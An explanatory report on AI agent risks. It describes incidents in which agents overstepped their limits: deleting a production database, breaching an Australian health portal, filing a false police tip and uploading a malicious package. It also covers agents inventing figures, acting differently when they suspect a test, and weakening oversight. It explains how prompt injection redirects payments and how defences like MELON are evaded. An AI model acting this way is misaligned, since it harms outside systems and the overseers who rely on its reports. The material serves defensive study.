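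In the best-known early incident, in 2025, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, the live copy that a business runs on, despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues list this incident alongside a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the required confirmation from its user. In both cases, the rule existed only as an instruction, and the agent had the access it needed to break the rule.

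The breach of an Australian government portal is much better documented, because ministers tabled almost 100 pages of emails and messages in parliament. In an internal evaluation in June 2026, OpenAI researchers asked an agent to find information about public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

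The agent found a flaw there that let it run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Nobody noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs. The company emailed the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the agent first entered the portal, by the count in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they opened it almost 36 hours later. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way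 too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company but also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The known harm was small: a compromised server, some exposed internal files and a great deal of officials' time. The case is useful because the request was ordinary. A person asked to look up health spending would normally stop when denied access and report that the figures were not public.

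### The false police tip

In October 2026 Anthropic described some milder cases from its evaluations and internal work, which Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* covers in detail. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview kept getting an error from a university's public analysis tool. It searched the site, found a flaw in another program on the server, and used that flaw to run the calculation there. In another, testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in a form but stop before submitting it. The model submitted the form several times, expecting a further confirmation page that never came.

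In the strangest case, the same small model had the job of making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. On 18 July the model submitted a tip claiming to remember seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal details, but did not mention submitting forms.

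The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police in early October. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* quotes the department as calling the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic read the transcript as the model producing sample content, with no sign of an attempt to deceive. That is plausible, but if the tip had reached investigators, they could still have wasted time on it.

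Anthropic calls most of the October cases persistence, meaning that the model could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Clubic's *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* reports that Anthropic traces this partly to training that mistakenly rewarded workarounds and partly to instructions that were ambiguous or impossible to follow. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a similar case published by OpenAI. A model asked for a company's earnings figures used, without permission, an access key it had found online, failed to get the figures, and invented them. In some of OpenAI's other cases, agents weakened people's ability to oversee them.

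### What the counts can bear

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of unexpected behaviour by mid-October 2026, including two that it rated critical. The count comes without the number of agent runs, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI cautions that its reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs and describes its first batch as incomplete.

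The companies also choose what to publish and when. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach in August but left it out of the six cases it released on 16 September, possibly because its reporting rules set a slower process for cases that affect outsiders. Outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki as a message board, and Fortune (2026) reported their evidence that OpenAI staff had probably known. OpenAI later explained it had not considered the episode a security incident.

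Companies can disclose only the incidents they know about, and outsiders sometimes discover them first. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had gained internet access and entered outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of that intrusion from Hugging Face, according to Martin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (2026). Yet Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call had decided the evaluation could continue.

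A growing list may therefore reflect a more thorough search as much as worse behaviour. In July, for example, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts it had missed. In September 2026, it reported that it had then scanned a much broader collection of roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

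Figures like these rarely come with a denominator. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts in the July review, but most of the reviewed runs presumably never offered the same opportunity. When Anthropic rebuilt the circumstances of the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Both rates can be accurate because the first covers a large mixture of tests, most of them unlike the situation Anthropic rebuilt.

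Neither figure measures how agents behave in office work. Anthropic ran the July models without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its released products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that cybersecurity tests also reward persistence and that developers run them many thousands of times. The cases show that capable agents sometimes break into systems during an assigned task. How often a company's purchasing agent would do anything comparable is unknown.

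### Whether these are ordinary software faults

A sceptic could accept all of this and still see nothing new in it. The Medicare portal had a security hole, and the tip form accepted anonymous submissions. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents began with a misconfiguration that left internet access open, although the model had been told in its prompts that there was none. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* argues that the cause was not a model deciding to break out. On this view, the model followed its instructions on a false premise, and the remedy is to configure the test properly.

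The practical half of this objection has good support. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report on safety research from a meeting in Singapore, conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Anthropic likewise believes that properly cutting the tests off from the internet would have prevented its four incidents.

But the setup error does not explain what the agents did afterwards. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve hidden text from a fictional machine. Instead, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the setting as a simulation in its written reasoning.

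Anthropic at first accepted that explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It then tested the explanation by restarting the model at various points in the transcript with edited evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to identify the systems as real. Anthropic now attributes the incident to biased reasoning and recklessness.

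Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company. It attacked anyway because it assumed that a company sharing the fictional target's name must be part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, whereas an engineer who investigates a conventional software fault can usually find and correct the line of code responsible. Ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the damage, which is a reason to require them, but they do not help anyone predict what an agent will do when one of them fails.

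### Whether more capable models are more predictable

Newer models do better on some measures. The newest models in Rabanser and colleagues' study broke fewer rules and gave better estimates of their own accuracy. Anthropic reports substantial progress on earlier simulations in which models resorted to blackmail. In its reconstruction of the PyPI incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took the harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

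The improvement has not been steady, however. Mythos 5 did worse than the other models Anthropic tested, and the company's checks before release had not revealed misconduct this severe. Those checks had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic safety document, reports a failure rate of 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview on one set of tests, down from 25% for Claude Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview was also the model that ran commands on the university's server. A model that rarely fails known tests can still behave unexpectedly outside them, and a more capable model can do more when that happens. A weaker agent might have tried the same things after seeing the university's error message, but failed.

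Another weakness of tests is that models increasingly recognise them. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 identified the conflict between grader and user as a test and produced the code the user wanted. Upstox reported that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more closely with safety expectations when it suspected an evaluation. Anthropic called the effect moderate and did not think it was hiding important problems, since the company also examined the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot use. Bengio and colleagues, however, regard behaviour that undermines testing as a major practical challenge.

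The PyPI incident suggests that models can behave worse under test as well as better, so good results may not even be an upper limit on how well they will behave in real use. Mythos 5 justified its attack by describing the real internet as a simulation, and the newer models took harmful actions in the reconstruction only after stating, correctly, that it was simulated. Anthropic is therefore unsure how far the 30% figure applies to real systems. A company that tests its purchasing agent on invented suppliers has the same difficulty. The agent may be more careful than usual because it has identified a test, or more reckless because it has concluded that no real money is involved, and the company will have little way to tell which from the orders until the suppliers are real.

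## Why tools, memory and permissions give attackers more ways in

Nobody was trying to make the agents in these incidents misbehave. An attacker keeps trying after each failure, so a weakness that would seldom cause trouble by accident can cause it every day once somebody has found it. A chatbot that drafts emails gives an attacker few openings, because its instructions come from the company's own staff and the worst it can do is write a bad email that a buyer then reads. The purchasing agent gives an attacker more, because it reads messages from strangers and spends the company's money.

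The agent therefore has a larger attack surface. The most important additions are outside content, tools, credentials, lasting memory and extensions from other developers.

### What an attacker gains from each addition

Attackers can reach the model through outside content, without an account or a password. Anyone can write to a company's purchasing address. Attackers can also put instructions in web pages, including in text that people can't see. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), describes attacks on browsing agents that place instructions in hidden parts of a page's code. In one study it cites, attackers could use a single planted passage to collect login details for many platforms. Images and sound recordings can also carry instructions.

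When an agent has tools, anyone who can influence the model's text can also influence events, because the scaffolding carries out the model's requests. In *Securing Agentic AI*, a largely theoretical catalogue of threats, Narajala and Narayan (2025) add that an attacker can deliberately chain permitted steps into the kind of harmful combination that Kaptein and colleagues worry about.

The agent also needs credentials to log in to the ordering system, and an attacker who can steer the agent can use those credentials without stealing them. The system will then record the attacker's order as an ordinary action by the company's own account. The attacker's reach depends on how much access the company gave the agent. If the agent logs in as the finance director because nobody set up an account with fewer permissions, the attacker can reach whatever the director can.

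Memory lets an attack outlast the message that started it. Suppose a fraudster's email leads the agent to save a note that a supplier has changed banks. The note stays after someone deletes the email, and next month the scaffolding passes it to the model along with the agent's genuine notes. If the agent then pays the fraudster, an investigator who checks that day's emails may find nothing wrong with them. Narajala and Narayan also warn of gradual poisoning, in which misleading information builds up in memory and influences later decisions.

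An extension is a ready-made module that connects an agent to another service. An attacker who writes or takes over a popular one gets into many agents at once. Like any software, the module may contain malicious code. It also comes with a description of when to use it, which the model reads as text, so the wording alone can steer the agent. The PyPI incident showed how easily a bad component spreads.

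Researchers have measured attacks through memory and extensions much less than attacks through emails and web pages. Chhabra and colleagues cite one study in which 83.3% of the agents tested were vulnerable to backdoors in the documents they retrieved, and 94.4% to prompt injection. Those figures are the shares of agents with each weakness, so they don't show how often an attack would work.

### How a supplier's email can redirect a payment

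In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. Greshake and colleagues set out this distinction in a 2023 paper.

Suppose a fraudster wants to steal the company's next payment for bearings. They email the purchasing address what looks like a quote from the usual supplier. A passage among the prices, written for software to read, presents a new bank account as part of the company's own payment procedure. The email has no virus or suspicious link, so an ordinary mail scanner has little to detect.

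The email has no effect until the agent looks for quotes and the scaffolding adds the email to the rest of the model's input. The scaffolding labels each part, but the model receives the labels and contents as a single stream of tokens. Developers train models to give the principal's words more weight than an email's. This usually works, but it is a learned tendency that nothing in the software enforces.

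If the passage succeeds, the model produces a request to change the supplier's bank details and then one to pay the invoice. The scaffolding checks that both requests are correctly formatted and that the agent has permission to make them. Both checks pass, and the bank receives a valid instruction from an authorised account. The company's own permissions were enough to move the money, so the fraudster did not have to break into anything.

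The agent might then tell its manager that it has paid for the bearings, which is what the manager expected to hear. The full log would show the change of account, but few people read full logs.

In mid-2025, a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot assistant showed that commercial products were vulnerable to this kind of attack. Chhabra and colleagues describe how an email could make Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and exploit every agent it fools.

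### Whether the paths multiply

Writers on security often warn that each new tool or source of data adds more risk than the last. Suppose the purchasing agent has eight tools that could do damage and reads five kinds of material that outsiders can write: emails, supplier websites, attached price lists, product reviews and delivery notices. An instruction in any of the five sources could trigger any of the eight tools, so there are 40 possible paths from an outsider to a harmful action. Adding a sixth source would create eight more paths, and removing one tool instead would eliminate five.

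Multiplying the sources by the tools correctly gives zero when an agent has no sources open to outsiders or no consequential tools. Adding them would give 13 here, but it would also give 13 for an agent with 13 tools that reads only what its manager types, although no outsider could reach that agent by this route. An agent that reads everything on the internet but has no consequential tools also has no paths.

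The chance of a successful attack doesn't grow in proportion to the number of paths, though, because all 40 run through the same model. If the model resists a trick in an email, it will probably resist the same trick in a price list. But a trick that works opens many paths at once.

The work of defending the agent also grows more slowly than the number of paths. One check in front of the payment tool covers all five paths to it, and checking every source and every tool would take 13 checks rather than one for each of the 40 paths. The company can also keep sources and tools apart. If the agent browses supplier websites only in sessions where it has no payment tool, an attacker can't use those sites to cause a payment unless the agent carries something into a later session in its notes.

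In another respect, 40 is too low. If an attack can use two different tools in a row, there are 5 × 8 × 7 = 280 possible sequences. Most would be useless to an attacker, but a company can't review 280 combinations as carefully as it can review eight tools. This is a good reason to start by asking which tools the agent can do without.

### What a data thief needs

An attacker can steal information through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The purchasing agent meets all three conditions because it can access the maximum price the company will pay for bearings, reads suppliers' emails and can reply to them.

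Without access to the price ceiling, the agent has nothing worth leaking. If it reads only the company's own records, an outsider has no way to ask it for the ceiling. If it can't send anything out, it may still be tricked into writing the figure down, but the supplier won't see it. The ability to send data out is the easiest of the three to overlook, because an agent without email may still be able to open web pages, and a web address can contain the stolen figure.

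Other kinds of damage don't require all three conditions. The fraudulent payment, for example, didn't depend on any secret. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which a marketing email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the day's summary. No data leaves the company, but the user misses the deadline. The three-part test is a good way to find possible leaks, but an agent that passes it can still do harm if untrusted text can influence how it uses any tool whose actions matter.

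### What the public competitions measured

Early tests of injection, such as AgentDojo in 2024, relied largely on fixed sets of attacks. Researchers have since paid members of the public to invent new ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts got an agent to break its rules, and every model failed repeatedly.

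Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These models had become fairly good at refusing a bad request from a user, but were much worse at ignoring the same request in a document.

Dziemian and colleagues report on a later competition, also on Gray Swan's platform, that tested only indirect attacks. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a file. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. Software checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

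Attackers succeeded at least some of the time against all 13 models, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. General ability explained little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded only about half as often against Kimi K2.

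The 27.1% rate from the first competition can't be compared directly with the much lower later rates, because it is successes divided by sessions, while the later rates are successes divided by individual attempts. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives about 3.4% for the first competition and 3.2% for the second. The scenarios and rules also differed, so the figures don't show whether agents as a group became safer between the two competitions.

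The headline success rate is also lower because an attack counts only if it stays hidden. The most resistant models, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of attempts, but in more than half of those cases the reply revealed the attack or failed another of the grader's conditions. If an agent sends a payment to a strange account and tells the manager, the money is still lost unless the bank can recover it.

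In other respects the competition was easier than a real attack, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over several exchanges.

The most useful finding may be that attacks often transferred to other scenarios and models. One template, which presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A company whose agent has never been attacked therefore can't assume the agent is safe, since a method developed against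 a stronger model may work on it immediately.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a three-week public bounty for injection attacks on agents in production software, which should give a better idea of how well real products resist these attacks.

### Why a low rate may not reassure

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

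Real attempts aren't independent, and published results show how much that matters. The last column of the table applies the formula to each model's success rate on a single attempt. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's September 2026 card. The tests differ, so each row is best read on its own.

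| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
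| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The formula is roughly accurate for a few attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's success over many, probably because some tasks are far harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks work 2% of the time on half of an agent's tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each task the attacker will have succeeded on about 43% of them, not the 63% the formula predicts. The remaining tasks may be ones where the model is robust, so more attempts of the same kind would achieve little.

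Attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because they can learn from failed attempts that the victim never sees. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. A fraudster could rent the model a company uses, practise on an imitation of its purchasing agent, and send the company only the email that worked. The company would see one attempt, with a much higher than 1% chance of success. Anthropic replies that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts on the real one make detection more likely. Both points reduce the danger, but the first is weaker for a popular product that thousands of companies use with its standard settings.

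How often attackers try matters as much as how often they succeed. If the purchasing agent reads 1,000 outside messages a day, one in 1,000 is an attack, and 1% of attacks succeed, the company can expect a successful attack about every 100 days. If only 0.1% succeed, it can expect one about every 1,000 days. Across 1,000 similar companies, that lower rate would still mean one successful attack a day on average. These volumes are invented. Nobody has published good figures for how many real messages contain injections, so it is hard to turn any benchmark score into an expected loss.

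### Whether newer models have solved it

The best models have become much more resistant to attack. Fable 5.1's attack success rate after 15 attempts was 1.0%, compared with 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Gray Swan ran the test, although Anthropic published the results. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 happened when it was operating a graphical interface, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. The purchasing agent would therefore be safer calling the ordering system directly than clicking through its website.

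However, a score on a fixed set of attacks can quickly become outdated. In July 2026, attacks on Opus 5 in this benchmark had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, the lowest for any model tested, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). By September, the rate for the same model had risen to 4.8%. Anthropic's report had added nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks in the meantime, which probably explains most of the increase.

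The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports an even better result, with no successful attacks on Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios. It contrasts this with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both can be true, because an agent that resists attack in 129 scenarios may still be vulnerable to other attacks. In the browser tests for its September card, Anthropic also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then tried them on newer ones. That is an easier test than facing an attacker who adapts to the newest model.

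### Defences that try to recognise an attack

Most early defences tried to stop the model from following planted instructions, rather than limit what happens if it does. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences, some against planted instructions and some against users seeking forbidden answers. The developers of most had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 people, and got past most of the defences over 90% of the time.

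The simplest defences change the prompt. One of them, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside material so that the model keeps following it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against this defence, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Some of these presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request doesn't stop such an attack, because the harmful action appears to be part of carrying out the request.

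Training a model on examples of attacks did little better in the same study. Fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The problem seems to be training on a fixed list of old attacks, not training in general. Training probably explains much of the large differences between companies' models in the later competition, and Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did.

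Training also has to leave the agent able to use what it reads. Suppliers' emails often contain legitimate instructions, such as quoting a reference number or ordering by Friday, and an agent that ignored them all would do the purchasing badly.

Filters are usually smaller models that check text for attacks before the main model reads it. Nasr and colleagues beat three of the four filters they tested more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks read like routine office policy, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block genuine messages. An honest supplier's email telling the purchasing agent that it has changed banks looks almost exactly like the fraudster's. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they stop less skilled attackers.

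Filters can also improve. In tests of a browser agent based on Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker's success rate was 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the company's older ones and 1.4% with its newer ones. Results were less impressive for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, where safeguards cut the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat.

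Another defence relies on a check the attacker doesn't know about. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising the material the agent is reading. If the agent tries to make the same payment on both runs, the instruction to pay must have come from the material. This adds a second run to every task, and Nasr and colleagues' automated attack still beat MELON 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked, because the planted text could tell the agent to behave differently when asked for a summary.

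These percentages are for attackers with time, skill and computing power, and in some cases feedback from the filter. Most criminals will have less, but a company deciding whether to let an agent make large payments has to plan for those who have more, because large payments attract them.

### Defences that limit what an agent can do

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the access its job requires. Under this rule, the purchasing agent might be allowed to pay only accounts already on file, and only a person could add an account, after phoning the supplier on a known number. The fraudulent email would then fail even if it fooled the model, because the payment system would reject the new account.

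Under this rule, the agent can no longer do everything by itself. A new supplier has to wait until somebody makes the call, which is a problem if the factory runs out of bearings on a Sunday. The rule also doesn't prevent harm within the agent's remaining permissions. A dishonest supplier already on file could still use a planted instruction to win an order at a bad price.

Asking a person to approve each risky action is more flexible, but people may start approving actions without checking them. Anthropic's coding agent now automates part of this review. One safeguard inspects incoming material for planted instructions and a separate classifier blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Two checks help most when they fail on different attacks. If each independently missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both, but if the same wording fooled both, the second check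 would add very little.

A stricter design keeps untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. The best-known example is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. One model receives only the manager's request and writes a short program to collect the quotes, find the cheapest and place an order. A second model reads the emails but has no tools, and can only fill in values such as a price. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies rules before each action. A rule could block payments to any account number that came from an email.

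With this design, the fraudster's email can't add a step to the plan, however persuasive it is, but it can still supply a false value. If it quotes a low price that the supplier never offered, the agent may choose that supplier, because the plan was to pick the cheapest.

The design suits tasks that someone can plan before reading the material. It works well for "Order from the cheapest of these five suppliers" but not for "Deal with whatever the suppliers have written", because the right steps for the second task depend on what the emails contain. The agent would have to either stop and ask the manager or let the emails influence what it does next, which the design exists to prevent. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. In return, the company gets a guarantee against the emails having that influence, which training has not yet provided.

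Dziemian and colleagues recommend defences of this type because the same attacks worked on so many different models. Their competition tested models but not these defences, so it is stronger evidence that the vulnerability is widespread than that the defences would work.

### Whether this is an ordinary security problem

Many security engineers will find all of this familiar. They have known since the 1980s about the "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. The principle of least privilege, which limits a program to the permissions it needs, is older still. On this view, companies need to apply the rules they already have, and treating agents as new may only give them an excuse for having skipped the basics.

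Narajala and Narayan disagree, arguing that existing frameworks treat an agent as a conventional program with a language model inside it, and so miss attacks on its planning and memory and attacks that combine several permitted actions. But they sort their nine threats under STRIDE, an established scheme with headings such as spoofing and tampering, which suggests that the old categories still fit reasonably well. They based their framework on published research and a review by seven specialists and didn't test it extensively on live systems, so it can't show that conventional precautions would fail.

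Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and careless websites would run them. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Nobody has found a way to do this inside a language model, which receives instructions and data in the same stream and has to interpret both. Developers can make a model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but they can't yet rule this out.

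Familiar remedies such as spending limits, narrow accounts, lists of approved payees and separate sessions work well outside the model, where they don't depend on it recognising an attack. Few companies have finished applying them to agents. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. It ranks developing detailed permission frameworks for agents third in importance among all AI security priorities. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, but the ranking fits the test results.

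The sceptics are therefore right about most of what a company should do first. They are less convincing if they mean that these precautions will solve the problem, because each one works by limiting what the agent can do. A purchasing agent that can't pay a new supplier is safe from the fraudster's email, but the company will be under pressure to lift that restriction the first time a competitor's agent buys the last bearings in stock.

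## How people use agents to do harm

The fraudster who emailed the purchasing agent had to trick someone else's software. A fraudster with their own agent can simply tell it to find 500 small manufacturers, work out who supplies each of them, and send each manufacturer a convincing invoice. The danger in this case comes from the principal, because the agent is following the principal's orders.

Securing agents against outsiders does not stop this kind of malicious use. Spending limits and narrow permissions protect a manufacturer because it wants its agent to stay within them, but a fraudster sets their own agent's permissions and has no reason to restrict it to protect victims.

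### The argument from skill, time and helpers

In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues argued that agents could greatly multiply the harm that one person or a small group can do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Serious harm usually takes a long chain of steps, which demand skill, time and often other people.
2. A chatbot can explain the steps, but an agent can carry them out, so the result depends less on what its user knows.
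3. Some people who would like to do harm, or more harm, hold back only because they lack the skill, time or helpers.
4. Capable agents will therefore lead to more harm, unless defenders gain at least as much from them.

In 2024, the use of agents to do harm was still largely a forecast. The gravest example was that an agent as capable as a human scientist might help a group with no expertise develop biological or chemical weapons. That year AgentHarm, a benchmark by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, showed that users could easily get agents to attempt crimes such as making fake passports. It tested whether models complied with criminal requests, but not how much a criminal would gain from their help. Better evidence has since come from AI companies' accounts of the customers they have banned.

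### The campaigns on record

The first large case dates from September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares five of them with the earlier campaign.

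| Who | Scale | What the AI did | What limited the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 targets, a handful breached | 80–90% of the tactical work | False results; people approved each major stage |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Login tokens for more than 40 organisations, taken in about 34 hours | Nearly all of that theft | People still chose targets and collected the money |
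| One French-speaking activist | 42 targets, internal access to at least 14 | Scouting, reviewing code and checking findings | Relied on stolen access to Claude |
| Russian-speaking thieves | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Much of the attack work, some of it unsupervised | Never reached the unreleased Claude model they wanted |
| Dating-app studio in China | At least 25,000 people deceived in two weeks | About 2.36 million messages from 4,700 invented personas | Needed real people for video calls |
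| French advertising company | About 70 fake news sites and 8,913 articles | Writing and publishing | Hardly any readers |

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. The company also sees only what people do with Claude, not what they would have managed without it, and the argument depends on that comparison. The hacking relied on things like stolen passwords and unpatched software, and no operation depended on a method that was entirely new to defenders.

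OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise describes criminals who fitted AI into their existing ways of working. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes the typical malicious user as still combining AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. This suggests that agents, if they have changed anything, have changed how much labour existing crimes take.

### How much skill the user still needs

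One criminal with only basic coding skills sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025). In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score that combined the user's intent and skill, how far the model could help, and the actual or potential damage. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, which means it accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

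This fits the claim that agents make skill matter less, but doesn't prove it. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and an expert in a hurry may write like a beginner. The sample also includes only people Anthropic caught.

Most of these users had the model help them prepare for attacks. 69% used it to help develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. More users may now be going beyond preparation. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

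Many of the people behind the serious cases already had relevant skills. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted roughly 50 organisations were undergraduates studying computing, and one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The weapons developers whom Anthropic banned used Claude to write software for hardware they already had and understood. One group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed. So far, there is clearer evidence that agents help people with some skill do more than that they turn novices into experts.

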